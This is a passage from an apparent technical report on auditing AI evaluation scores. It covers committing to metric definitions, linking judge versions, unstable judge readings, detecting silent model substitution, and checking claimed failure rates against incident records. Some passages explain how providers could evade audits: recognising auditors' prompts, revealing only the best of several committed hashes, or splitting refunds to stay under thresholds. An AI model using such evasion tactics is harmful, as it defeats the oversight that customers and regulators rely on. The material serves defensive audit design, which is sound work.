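Advance commitment doesn't help against a definition that is always lenient. If the provider knows that counting failures per conversation will give a lower rate every month than counting them per customer, it can declare that definition honestly and benefit indefinitely. Burnat and Davidson's Drift strategy represents this case with a constant bias. Comparisons between months remain fair, but the reported failure rate is too low every month. Customers or regulators have to challenge the definition,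 which they can at least do once they can read it.

### Committing in advance

The simplest tool is registration. Before the month begins, the provider sends its version record to an auditor or a public register, which dates it. Anyone can later compare the published score with what the provider promised to calculate.

A registration can still leave gaps. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) registered a test of whether AI judges could mark essays as accurately as trained people. On four sets of English essays, the best AI judge beat the human benchmark on one and fell short on the other three. The registration hadn't specified how many sets a judge had to beat the benchmark on, so the result could be defended as either a pass or a failure. Sunkavalli disclosed both readings and counted it as a failure. A provider with a contract at stake might prefer to count it as a pass. The support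 assistant's record should therefore also settle details such as rounding, unreadable conversations and failures discovered after the end of the month.

If the provider doesn't want to publish its settings yet, it can publish a hash of them. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and the smallest change to the file produces a completely different string. The procedure has four steps:

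1. The provider writes all its settings into one file and adds a long random string, so that nobody can find the settings by hashing likely guesses.
2. It calculates the hash and publishes it, with the date, before the first conversation it will score.
3. It gives the file to the auditor, either immediately or when it publishes the score.
4. The auditor calculates the hash again. If the two match, the file is the one the provider committed to, because nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash under a modern function such as SHA-256.

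A matching hash doesn't prove that the provider used the settings in the file, so the auditor has to rescore some stored conversations with those settings and check that the results agree. The provider could also publish five hashes for five definitions and later reveal only the file with the best result, which would bring back the inflation of 1.163σ. The register should therefore accept only one hash per metric and period, or require the provider to reveal every file it has committed to.

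### Linking old scores to new ones

A provider sometimes has good reason to change its settings. The judge model's maker may withdraw it, or the failure definition may turn out to miss a serious problem. Readers can then see from the label that the old and new scores aren't directly comparable, but not how much of any difference between them comes from the change in settings.

The provider can find out by scoring the same conversations with both versions. In the example at the start of this section, the old judge would flag 288 of 10,000 conversations and the new one 189. The assistant's replies are identical, so the whole difference comes from the judge. The provider can publish both figures for a month or two, rescore older conversations with the new version, and mark the change on its chart.

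Sunkavalli shows how large such a difference can be when only the judge's model changes. Twelve AI judges marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. All five comparisons between an older and a newer model from the same company showed a shift that chance could not explain.

| Old judge → new judge | Change in the average mark |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
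| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 → Llama 4 | −71 |

If a school had moved from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, its pupils' marks would have fallen by 133 points with no change in their writing. Recalibrating each version against 100 essays with human marks removed this false decline on average, but any single recalibration could still be off by about 13 points in either direction. These errors accumulate, so after four independent version changes, the link to the first version would be uncertain by about 26 points.

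Sunkavalli also tested how many essays an evaluator must rescore to notice a change. Rescoring 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift took about 100. The same check on the support assistant needs far more conversations, because its judge gives only a pass or a fail and the two versions disagree on roughly 1 conversation in 100. A set of 100 conversations would have a 37% chance of containing no disagreements, while a set of 1,000 would contain about ten.

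One correction may not fit every case. On one set of English essays, all 11 judges tested were harsher towards better essays, so adding the same number of points to every mark would still leave good writers at a disadvantage. A new judge for the support assistant might be more lenient than the old one only about refunds. If the provider calculated one overall adjustment, it would become wrong when the share of refund requests rose. Linking each kind of request separately avoids this but requires more labels.

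A provider also has to compare the two versions while both are available. The company behind one of Sunkavalli's judges withdrew it after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. If a provider waits until its old judge is withdrawn, it can still score old conversations with the new version, but it can't find out how the old judge would have scored new ones.

Lonkar raises a related problem, which is that small losses can add up over a chain of comparisons between versions of an AI agent. When a new reference version replaces the old one, he requires a direct "bridge test" between the two, and he adds up the losses that these tests allow. If each new version of the support assistant may fail up to 0.1 percentage points more often than the last, ten replacements could double the failure rate from 1% to 2% even if every version passes its comparison. An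 auditor should therefore also compare the latest version with the earliest one that still runs.

### Two revisions of public measures

METR's time horizon is a well-documented example of a linked series. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced the first version and enlarged the test from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, tasks were easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. It also moved the tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used system from the UK AI Security Institute.

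| Model | Old horizon (minutes) | New horizon (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Older models' scores fell and newer models' scores rose, so no single conversion factor can turn an old score into a new one. Progress also looked faster under the new version, with the horizon of the best models since 2023 doubling every 131 days instead of every 165. The new estimates generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. Even so, a company could compare GPT-5's old and new scores and advertise a 55% improvement, although the model hadn't changed.

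METR separated the effect of the software from that of the tasks by running the same tasks on both systems. On the new tasks, three models' horizons differed by at most three minutes between systems. On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, so the software had some effect, but METR attributes most of the revision to the changed tasks and to chance variation between runs.

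METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models, so the series combines old and new estimates. The other models were no longer publicly available, would have needed major changes to the software, or were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For its chart from 2019 onwards, METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and disclosed this. The doubling time over that period stayed at 196 days, partly because the old and new charts share those early points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes current results, keeps both versions under separate labels.

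In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its formula. An unnecessary penalty had made the fitted curves too shallow, and removing it shortened recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The correction didn't change the tasks, so a reader who knows only that a figure comes from the 228-task version can't tell which formula produced it. The reader also needs the version's effective date.

FrontierCode's scoring rules changed between versions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test of whether an AI agent's repair to open-source software is good enough for the project's maintainers to accept. A repair that fails any essential requirement scores zero, and the others get a weighted score for quality. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the revised version also gives zero to runs flagged for unfair use of the internet, such as consulting a source that contains the solution.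 An agent that habitually looks up solutions can therefore score lower on the revised version without behaving any differently.

Epoch AI, a research group, lists version 2.0 scores separately instead of adding them to the 1.1 series. It also states which of several possible results it shows: the weighted score on the 100 hardest tasks, at the reasoning effort where each model did best. Selecting the best reasoning effort gives every model the best of several attempts. That is reasonable for comparing what models can achieve, but a customer who runs the model at a cheaper setting should expect worse results.

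### Fixed settings that gave unstable readings

Declaring a version assumes that the same settings will give the same reading later. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested this assumption for AI judges on shared endpoints, the online services through which many customers use the same model. They had planned to study whether a model can predict from a partial solution if the final answer will be correct, but first they had to show that its readings were repeatable. Neither of their two attempts reached the level of agreement they had registered in advance.

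In the first attempt, the model estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, and later did so again. The median change in the estimates was less than 0.01, but agreement between the two rankings of the solutions was only 0.400, where 1 means identical rankings and 0.90 was required. Most solutions were practically tied. The smallest gap between two of them was typically less than a billionth, so a tiny change could reverse their order. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank.

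The second attempt used a different protocol, in which the judge ranked ten candidates. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests and repeated them the next day, identical to the last byte. The judge returned exactly the same ranking 78 times, when the registered standard required 99. The same data could have looked much better under other definitions:

| Definition of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole ranking is the same | 78% |
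| The first place is the same | 95% |
| A given pair of candidates is in the same order | 98.6% |

Had the researchers chosen afterwards, they could have reported that their judge was almost perfectly stable. The registration obliged them to report 78%.

The disagreement had little to do with waiting a day between runs. In a follow-up with repeated runs on two days, median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. Medians for four providers' services ranged from 74% to 88%. A likely cause of the disagreement is that servers process requests from many customers together, and the mix of requests slightly changes the calculations. When the researchers ran a model on their own server with software designed to prevent this, well-formed rankings agreed 98.7% of the time while the server was quiet and 89.3% when it was busy. The experiment covered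 only one model on one set-up, so it doesn't establish what caused the disagreement on the shared services.

Ranking ten nearly equal candidates is an extremely hard test of stability, whereas most of the support assistant's conversations are clear successes, so its overall rate should be steadier than the individual verdicts. If the judge flags 200 borderline conversations out of 10,000 half the time each, a second run will change about 100 verdicts, but the total number of flags will typically change by only about ten, or 0.1 percentage points. The serious-failure rate is less stable because one changed verdict among ten cases changes it by a tenth.

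Several readings can be combined into a steadier one. Zhu and Zhang simulated combining rankings from repeated calls and found that two combined results would match exactly 94% of the time with three calls each, and 98% with five. The provider has to fix the number of calls and the method of combining them in advance, or it could keep calling until it liked the answer. Repetition also doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh or too lenient. Sunkavalli found that averaging made the essay marks more stable but not more accurate.

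### What a declaration cannot prevent

A provider can openly declare a bad calibration. The support assistant's record might define a failure so narrowly that paying a refund twice doesn't count, or name a judge that often misses data leaks. Sunkavalli's results show that even a recalibrated judge can be unfit for its purpose. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all essays. Calibration with 100 human-marked essays cut this to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter.

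An auditor can set a minimum standard for the judge before accepting a version. *Measurement Without Validity* proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 when the results will decide whether a system may be deployed or will go to a regulator, and 0.67 for exploratory work. Alpha measures agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 the level expected by chance. These thresholds are one paper's proposals, not established limits. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends fixing such thresholds before collecting data and testing the judge for known weaknesses, for example by giving it a long and a short version of the same answer. But agreement with people helps only if the people are right. Lonkar acknowledges the same problem in his own method, where the statistical guarantee holds only relative to the reference evaluator if that evaluator is systematically wrong.

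A provider can also use new versions to hide a poor record. After a bad quarter, the provider of the support assistant could announce version 5, declare earlier scores not comparable and begin a new chart. Each version might be replaced before anyone could establish a reliable failure rate. An auditor can require the provider to run the old version alongside the new one for a fixed period, and to rescore at least a year of stored conversations. The auditor can also record how each change moved the score. If honest changes are equally likely to raise or lower the failure rate, five in a row would all lower it by chance only about 3% of the time. Such a run would justify a closer look at the reasons given for the changes, though real corrections may well tend to move the rate in the same direction.

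Publishing the whole record creates a different problem, because anyone who wants a better score, including the provider's engineers, can see exactly what the judge rewards. If the judge gives long answers higher scores, engineers can make the assistant wordier. If a loss above $500 counts as serious, the assistant can split a mistaken $900 refund into two payments of $450. A provider that runs the judge itself already knows the thresholds, so secrecy can't stop it from using them. An outside auditor who runs the judge can withhold some details from the provider.

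The failure definition, thresholds, weights and exclusions should usually be public, since customers can't interpret the score without them. The auditor can keep the judge's exact prompt and the labelled reference conversations private, publish their hash, and release them once that version is no longer in use. Until then, customers have to trust the auditor about the prompt and conversations.

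## Checking that the system tested is the system served

A version record names the exact model behind a score, but readers have only the provider's word that customers get the same one. Suppose an auditor confirms in March that the support assistant fails in 1% of conversations. In April, the provider starts sending a fifth of its traffic to a cheaper model that fails in 3%. The March score still correctly describes the system the auditor tested, but customers now get one that fails in

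0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4% of conversations.

Continuous sampling of live traffic would eventually show the increase. A benchmark score or a yearly audit would go on showing 1%.

### How a system changes without notice

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, use that title's term for changes that materially affect how a system behaves towards its users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. Such changes can happen in several places:

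- **The name.** A snapshot identifier should always refer to one unchanging version of a model. Many providers also offer an alias, a convenient name that they can redirect to a newer version. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it put ten documented releases behind it.
- **The instructions and filters around the model.** Microsoft's Azure service adds a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, and OpenAI's own service doesn't. The same model can therefore refuse a request at one company and answer it at the other.
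- **The weights.** These are the numbers a model learned in training. A company can compress them by storing each with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers. Together AI publishes the number format it uses for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while Groq serves the same model without saying.
- **The routing.** A provider can send some requests to another model, for example at busy times. None of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosed the route in its responses.

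### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard covers nine companies that serve their own models and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock, that also serve other companies' models. It scores the nine providers on 29 questions about topics including version names, changelogs, model retirement and safety evaluations, for a maximum of 37 points. The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4% of the maximum. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The scorecard uses four separate criteria for the hosts, and six of the seven met three of them.

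The providers did well at naming and testing their models, and badly at connecting the two.

| What an outsider can find | Providers |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to request one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| A public list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a snapshot customers can request | 1 of 9 |
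| A way to tie a response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which snapshot produced which results. Developers request dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", so they can't tell from the report whether a result came from the snapshot they use. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to the released model by stating that it had evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some results for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

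Naming the snapshot doesn't confirm that the system tested is the one served, because the model name in a response is only the provider's statement. Abraham and Bucknall found the strongest identifier at Replicate, a host that labels each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same version later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version they request, but the practice shows that unchanging identifiers are technically feasible.

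One author scored all the companies. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score, but didn't score independently. The evidence came from public documents and ordinary developer access, so a zero means that outsiders couldn't find evidence of a practice, and the company may still follow it internally. Meta's low score is especially uncertain because its service was partly closed to new users during the study.

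### One audit repeated over 13 months

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, tested how long an audit result lasts. Models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and its founder's profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times. Facchini ran this audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in all.

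By the second round, the providers had retired two of the four models used in the first, and a host had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini used. Only OpenAI's "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14", a dated snapshot, was still available under its old name, and it no longer behaved the same way. Facchini compared nine effects, such as the extra money for founders from elite universities. Together they had changed by more than chance would explain (*p* = 0.005), although the prompts were byte-for-byte identical. The average advantage of an elite university fell from €16,950 to €12,966, and an advantage for French names disappeared.

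None of the nine changes was significant on its own under the study's stricter test, which accounts for multiple comparisons and the small number of founder names. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in the overall pattern than for any individual change. A repeat five weeks later found no detectable difference from September 2026, so ordinary variation between runs is a less likely explanation.

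The main bias kept the same direction across every model and date, with founders from elite universities receiving more money in all 16 runs of the standard pitch. When Facchini tried six models on six different pitches, the advantage was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations. Its size and form varied much more. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded €30,435 more. With its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points while the gap in amounts fell to €9,403, so an auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported a large improvement.

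Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can expire, which have the same consequence for a customer who relies on it. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model. Anthropic did this openly on July 1, 2026, when it returned Fable 5 to service with the same weights and a new safety filter. In product drift, the name comes to refer to a different model or to none. On October 8, 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" now went to "gemini-3.8-flash". Facchini can't tell which kind of drift affected the OpenAI snapshot, because the answers alone don't reveal the cause and the 2025 logs didn't record which model the service reported using.

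### Comparing the outputs of two endpoints

An auditor who suspects a substitution can compare the provider's endpoint with one that runs a trusted copy of the model the provider claims to serve.

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to both, several times each and with the same settings.
2. A program measures how similar the answers are, for instance by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates: difference = similarity within the first set + similarity within the second set − 2 × similarity between the sets.
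3. The program shuffles all the answers into two random groups and calculates the difference again. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times to find out how large a difference chance can produce.
4. The auditor flags the provider if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that a provider can easily evade this test. When a compressed model answered 20% of the requests, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would flag an honest one. With smaller models, it caught compression less than 20% of the time even when the compressed version answered every request. Honest providers may also fail the test, because different serving software can change a model's answers.

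A newer test by Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, copes better with both problems. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers is to it. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Each answer gets the score

*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation,

and a score above 3 marks it as an outlier. Honest choices, such as a setting that makes answers more varied, tend to shift all the scores together. The method therefore first adjusts for one overall shift and then counts the remaining outliers. It flags the provider if there are more of them than the claimed model itself produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In the experiments, the limit was between five and eight outliers in 200 answers.

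An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. When 10% of requests went to another model, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The table shows the results for one claimed model, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B.

| Model that answers 10% of the requests | Detected, short answers | Detected, long answers |
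|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B from its developer's own platform | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show that detection can depend on who serves the substitute as well as on which model it is. The test may miss a provider that quietly keeps part of its traffic on the previous release, or one that compresses the weights heavily and gives short answers. On 26 honest endpoints, the chance of a false alarm was at most 6.9% per audit. At that rate, monthly audits of an honest provider would produce 0.8 false alarms a year on average, so a single flag justifies only an investigation. One endpoint openly adds its own instructions to every request, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with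 long ones. An auditor would have to find out separately whether the model had changed or only its instructions.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a reseller sends to another model, not just whether it sends any. That share matters to the support assistant's customers because it determines how far the real failure rate could be from the published one.

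Mei and colleagues' method needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. Any test of this kind also fails if the provider recognises the auditor's prompts and sends only those to the claimed model. Auditors can make their prompts harder to recognise by sending realistic requests from ordinary customer accounts. However, six of the nine providers on the scorecard have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

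### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones, which reveal much more than the finished text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them to detect whether an endpoint has changed since an earlier date:

1. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the top candidates.
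2. They repeat the request, because the values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, and average the results for each candidate token.
3. They do the same later and calculate the average absolute difference between the old and new averages.
4. They shuffle the old and new readings to find out how large a difference chance would produce.

At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks with the new method would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for the older method of comparing outputs. On 290 deliberately altered versions of small open models, the new method's AUC (the probability that a test scores a changed model higher than an unchanged one) was 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the older method and 0.5 for guessing. The new method could detect changes as small as one step of additional training.

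The researchers then watched 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. They counted only large shifts, with an average difference above 1, which corresponds to probabilities changing by a factor of about 2.7. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

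Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach returned log probabilities. A provider can also stop returning them, refuse requests for a single token, or recognise the letter "x" and treat it differently. Because the method compares an endpoint only with its own past, it can't detect that a provider has served the wrong model from the first day.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for endpoints that hide their probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely. Even with randomness set to its minimum, such a prompt sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the same token then appears every time. If the tokens are still tied, three replies to one prompt will match by chance a quarter of the time. With five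 such prompts, the replies to every prompt will match by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

The researchers found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of 131 endpoints. Hourly checks with an AUC of 0.9 would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. When the researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, eight changed and did not change back. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

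Neither method can show whether a change affects how often the support assistant fails. New graphics processors might alter the probabilities without affecting the failure rate, while a new rule in the refund tool could cause many failures and leave the model's first token unchanged.

### Attesting which model is running

Attestation gives customers signed evidence of the software a server has loaded. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose contents the server's operator can't read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how the processor and the graphics chips each produce part of this evidence, and *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) gives a working example that also covers the model's files. For the support assistant, the procedure could look like this:

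1. The provider packages its serving software with the hashes of the approved model files. The auditor tests this version and records the package's hash.
2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the package it has loaded and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The graphics chips produce their own signed report.
3. The software hashes the model files and refuses to start if they differ from the approved ones.
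4. Before sending a request, the customer's software checks the signatures, compares the hash with the auditor's record and opens an encrypted connection to that server.

If the provider compressed the weights or replaced the model, the files would change and the server wouldn't start. If the provider changed the list of approved files, the package's hash would no longer match the auditor's. A hash doesn't reveal the weights, so a company with a closed model could use this check without publishing the model.

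Protection slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues tested a model with 8 billion parameters on one Nvidia chip and found that protection reduced total output by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with a single request. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a slowdown of under 7% for a model of that size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

Adoption is the larger obstacle. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service, and Google sells protected servers but doesn't offer attestation for requests to its Gemini models. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could meet a legal requirement within two to three years by adapting existing technology.

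Attestation covers only what is inside the package. If the support assistant's safety filter, customer database or refund tool runs on another server, the provider can change it without affecting the hash. Customers also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone using an ordinary chat window has no software for the fourth step.

An auditor with access to the weights can instead rerun logged requests. *DiFR* (2025) compares a provider's answers with those the declared weights, number format, sampling settings and random seed should produce, allowing for harmless numerical differences. This can uncover a past substitution if the log is genuine.

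Cryptography could remove the need to trust the hardware or the log. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took several minutes to produce each proof for a 13-billion-parameter model. At three minutes each, proofs for a million replies would take 5.7 years of computing. But an auditor could demand proofs for only a random sample, chosen after the replies were given. If a different model had produced 10% of the replies, a sample of 50 would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one of that model's replies, for which the provider couldn't produce a valid proof.

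### When to audit again

Regulators often require audits at fixed intervals. New York City, for example, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have had the tools audited for bias within the past year. This schedule is easy to enforce, but if the tools can change at any time, a change will go unexamined for six months on average.

The tracking study's 37 suspected changes average 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were independent and equally likely at every endpoint, an endpoint would have a 58% chance of changing at least once between yearly audits. The true chance is probably lower, because changes tend to cluster. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 entries in a public registry of tools for AI agents for 89 days. About 1.5% of entries changed on a typical day. If those changes had been spread randomly, 36% of entries would have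 changed at least once in 30 days. Only 11.9% did, because the same few entries kept changing.

In Bharti's data, auditing the 5% of registry entries with the most past changes would have caught only about a tenth of the entries whose descriptions changed next. Most of the entries that changed next had no history of description changes, and about half were new to the registry. Bharti recommends rechecking an entry whenever the hash of its description changes, and checking the whole registry periodically. The hash covers only the description, so a tool that behaves differently under the same description would go undetected until someone tested it.

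Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for AI systems, each with its own consequence. The examples here apply them to the support assistant.

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: test results or refusals shift beyond a threshold, or a dangerous new ability appears | Failures on a fixed set of refund requests double | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift: answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Replies under the same model name become much longer | Update the documentation |
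| Component: the provider changes its instructions, filters, routing, tools or similar parts | A new instruction tells the assistant when to offer refunds | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Different consequences keep the costs manageable, since a provider that edits its instructions every week can't repeat a full evaluation each time. The thresholds are still undecided, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They expect providers to optimise for the prompts used in the triggers, so they suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them private. A provider could also stay below the threshold by splitting a large change into several smaller ones, unless the auditor compares every new version with the last fully audited one.

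Component triggers depend on the provider to report its own changes, and providers have a poor record of giving advance notice. Facchini found that stated notice periods for retiring a model ranged from none to six months, and that no contract guaranteed a stable model. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months' notice and gave three. Outsiders therefore need a drift check that works without the provider's cooperation, and a fixed date for a full audit in case both the provider's reports and the drift check miss a change.

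For the support assistant, an auditor could run one of the cheap tracking methods every day and have people judge 1,100 new conversations after each alarm or reported change. That sample would reveal a jump in the failure rate from 1% to 3%, but not a doubling of the much rarer serious failures.

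## Checking scores against incident records

Outsiders may not have access to the conversations needed to confirm the support assistant's claimed serious-failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But serious failures often leave traces in complaints, disputed payments, lawsuits and news stories. An auditor can calculate how many of these incident records should turn up each month if the claim is true.

### The expected number of reports

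The test starts with a multiplication:

expected reports = exposure × claimed serious-failure rate × reporting rate

Exposure is the amount of use over which incidents could have occurred, here the number of conversations. The reporting rate is the share of real incidents that end up in the records. If customers report 30% of serious failures, an honest provider should expect

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.30 = 3 reports a month.

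The auditor compares this with the number that actually arrived, after removing duplicates, checking that each case meets the provider's definition of a serious failure, and assigning it to the month of the conversation. The number will vary by chance even if the claim is true. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare and independent events, gives the probability of exactly *k* reports when the expected number is *μ*:

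probability = *μᵏ* × exp(−*μ*) / *k*!

With *μ* = 3, the probability of nine or more reports is about 0.4%. Nine reports would therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but only if the assumed reporting rate is right. If a news story had prompted customers to report 90% of failures that month, an honest provider would receive nine reports on average.

| Reporting rate | Expected reports a month | Fewest reports that refute the claim at the 5% level | Chance of no reports if the claim is true |
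|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 4 | 37% |
| 30% | 3 | 7 | 5% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 100% | 10 | 16 | Less than 0.01% |

An auditor who doesn't know the reporting rate has to use the bottom row, because an honest provider's customers might have reported every failure. The auditor can then refute the claim only if there are 16 or more reports, and will miss many false claims. Suppose the true rate is three times the claimed one and customers report 30% of failures, so that nine reports arrive in an average month. An auditor who knew the reporting rate would refute the claim in 79% of months, and one who didn't would do so in only 2%. Waiting longer doesn't help the second auditor, because a year brings about 108 reports, fewer than the 120 or so expected for an honest provider with full reporting.

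A low number of reports is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Three reports in a month could come from an honest provider with 10 serious failures, of which customers report 30%, or from a provider with 50, of which customers report 6%. Even if the auditor is certain of the 30%, three reports rule out only true rates above about 2.6 in 100,000. If there are no reports, the 3/*n* bound applies, but *n* must be multiplied by the reporting rate. At 30%, a month without reports supports a rate below 1 in 100,000, and at 10% only a rate below 3 in 100,000. An auditor should therefore use the highest plausible reporting rate when trying to refute a claim and the lowest when deciding whether to accept it.

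The reporting rate also depends on the kind of failure. A customer who receives $900 by mistake has little reason to complain, whereas one who loses $900 will probably call the same day. Suppose the assistant makes five overpayments and five wrongful charges a month, and customers report 5% of the overpayments and 55% of the wrongful charges, for an average of three reports a month. If the engineers stop the wrongful charges but a new bug triples the overpayments, serious failures rise from 10 to 15 a month while the expected number of reports falls to 0.75. An auditor who applied the old 30% reporting rate would think the assistant had become much safer.

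### Clusters and false alarms

The Poisson formula assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely, but a single bad update can cause half a dozen failures in an afternoon. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, found such clustering in records of self-driving cars on California roads from December 2017 to November 2019. They analysed 479 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much around the trend as the Poisson model predicts, and Pony AI's three times as much, while Cruise's and Zoox's were close to the prediction. Under the Poisson model, Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, but once the margin of error allowed for clustering, the trend was indistinguishable from no change.

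If reports about the support assistant clustered as much as Waymo's disengagements, nine or more would arrive in about 3.3% of months instead of 0.4%, under a common model for clustered counts. The auditor would then need nine reports instead of seven to reject the claim at the 5% level. Grouping reports by cause also helps, because nine reports of one broken refund tool are weaker evidence of the assistant's usual failure rate than nine unrelated reports.

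Drug companies and regulators have long used a similar comparison for vaccines. *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool* explains that they compare the number of people who fall ill after vaccination with the number who would have fallen ill anyway. But *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals* cautions that people underreport side effects, and that companies mostly use sales to estimate how many patients took a product.

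Experience with vaccines suggests caution about acting on a single alarm. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested such comparisons on outcomes that vaccines don't cause and on artificial side effects that the researchers had added to the data. In the large databases, most analyses missed no more than 20% of the added side effects, but they raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated outcomes. Recalibration reduced false alarms to the intended level, but the analyses then missed more of the added side effects.

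An auditor can track something the product can't influence. The support assistant, for example, has no effect on late deliveries. If complaints about late deliveries jump in the same month as complaints about the assistant, customers may be complaining more in general.

### Estimating the failures nobody reported

The test needs a reporting rate, and nobody can count unreported failures directly. The overlap between two incomplete lists can provide an estimate, however. The method is called capture-recapture, because biologists use it to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in the next catch. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* gives the formula for two sources:

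total = cases in source A × cases in source B / cases in both

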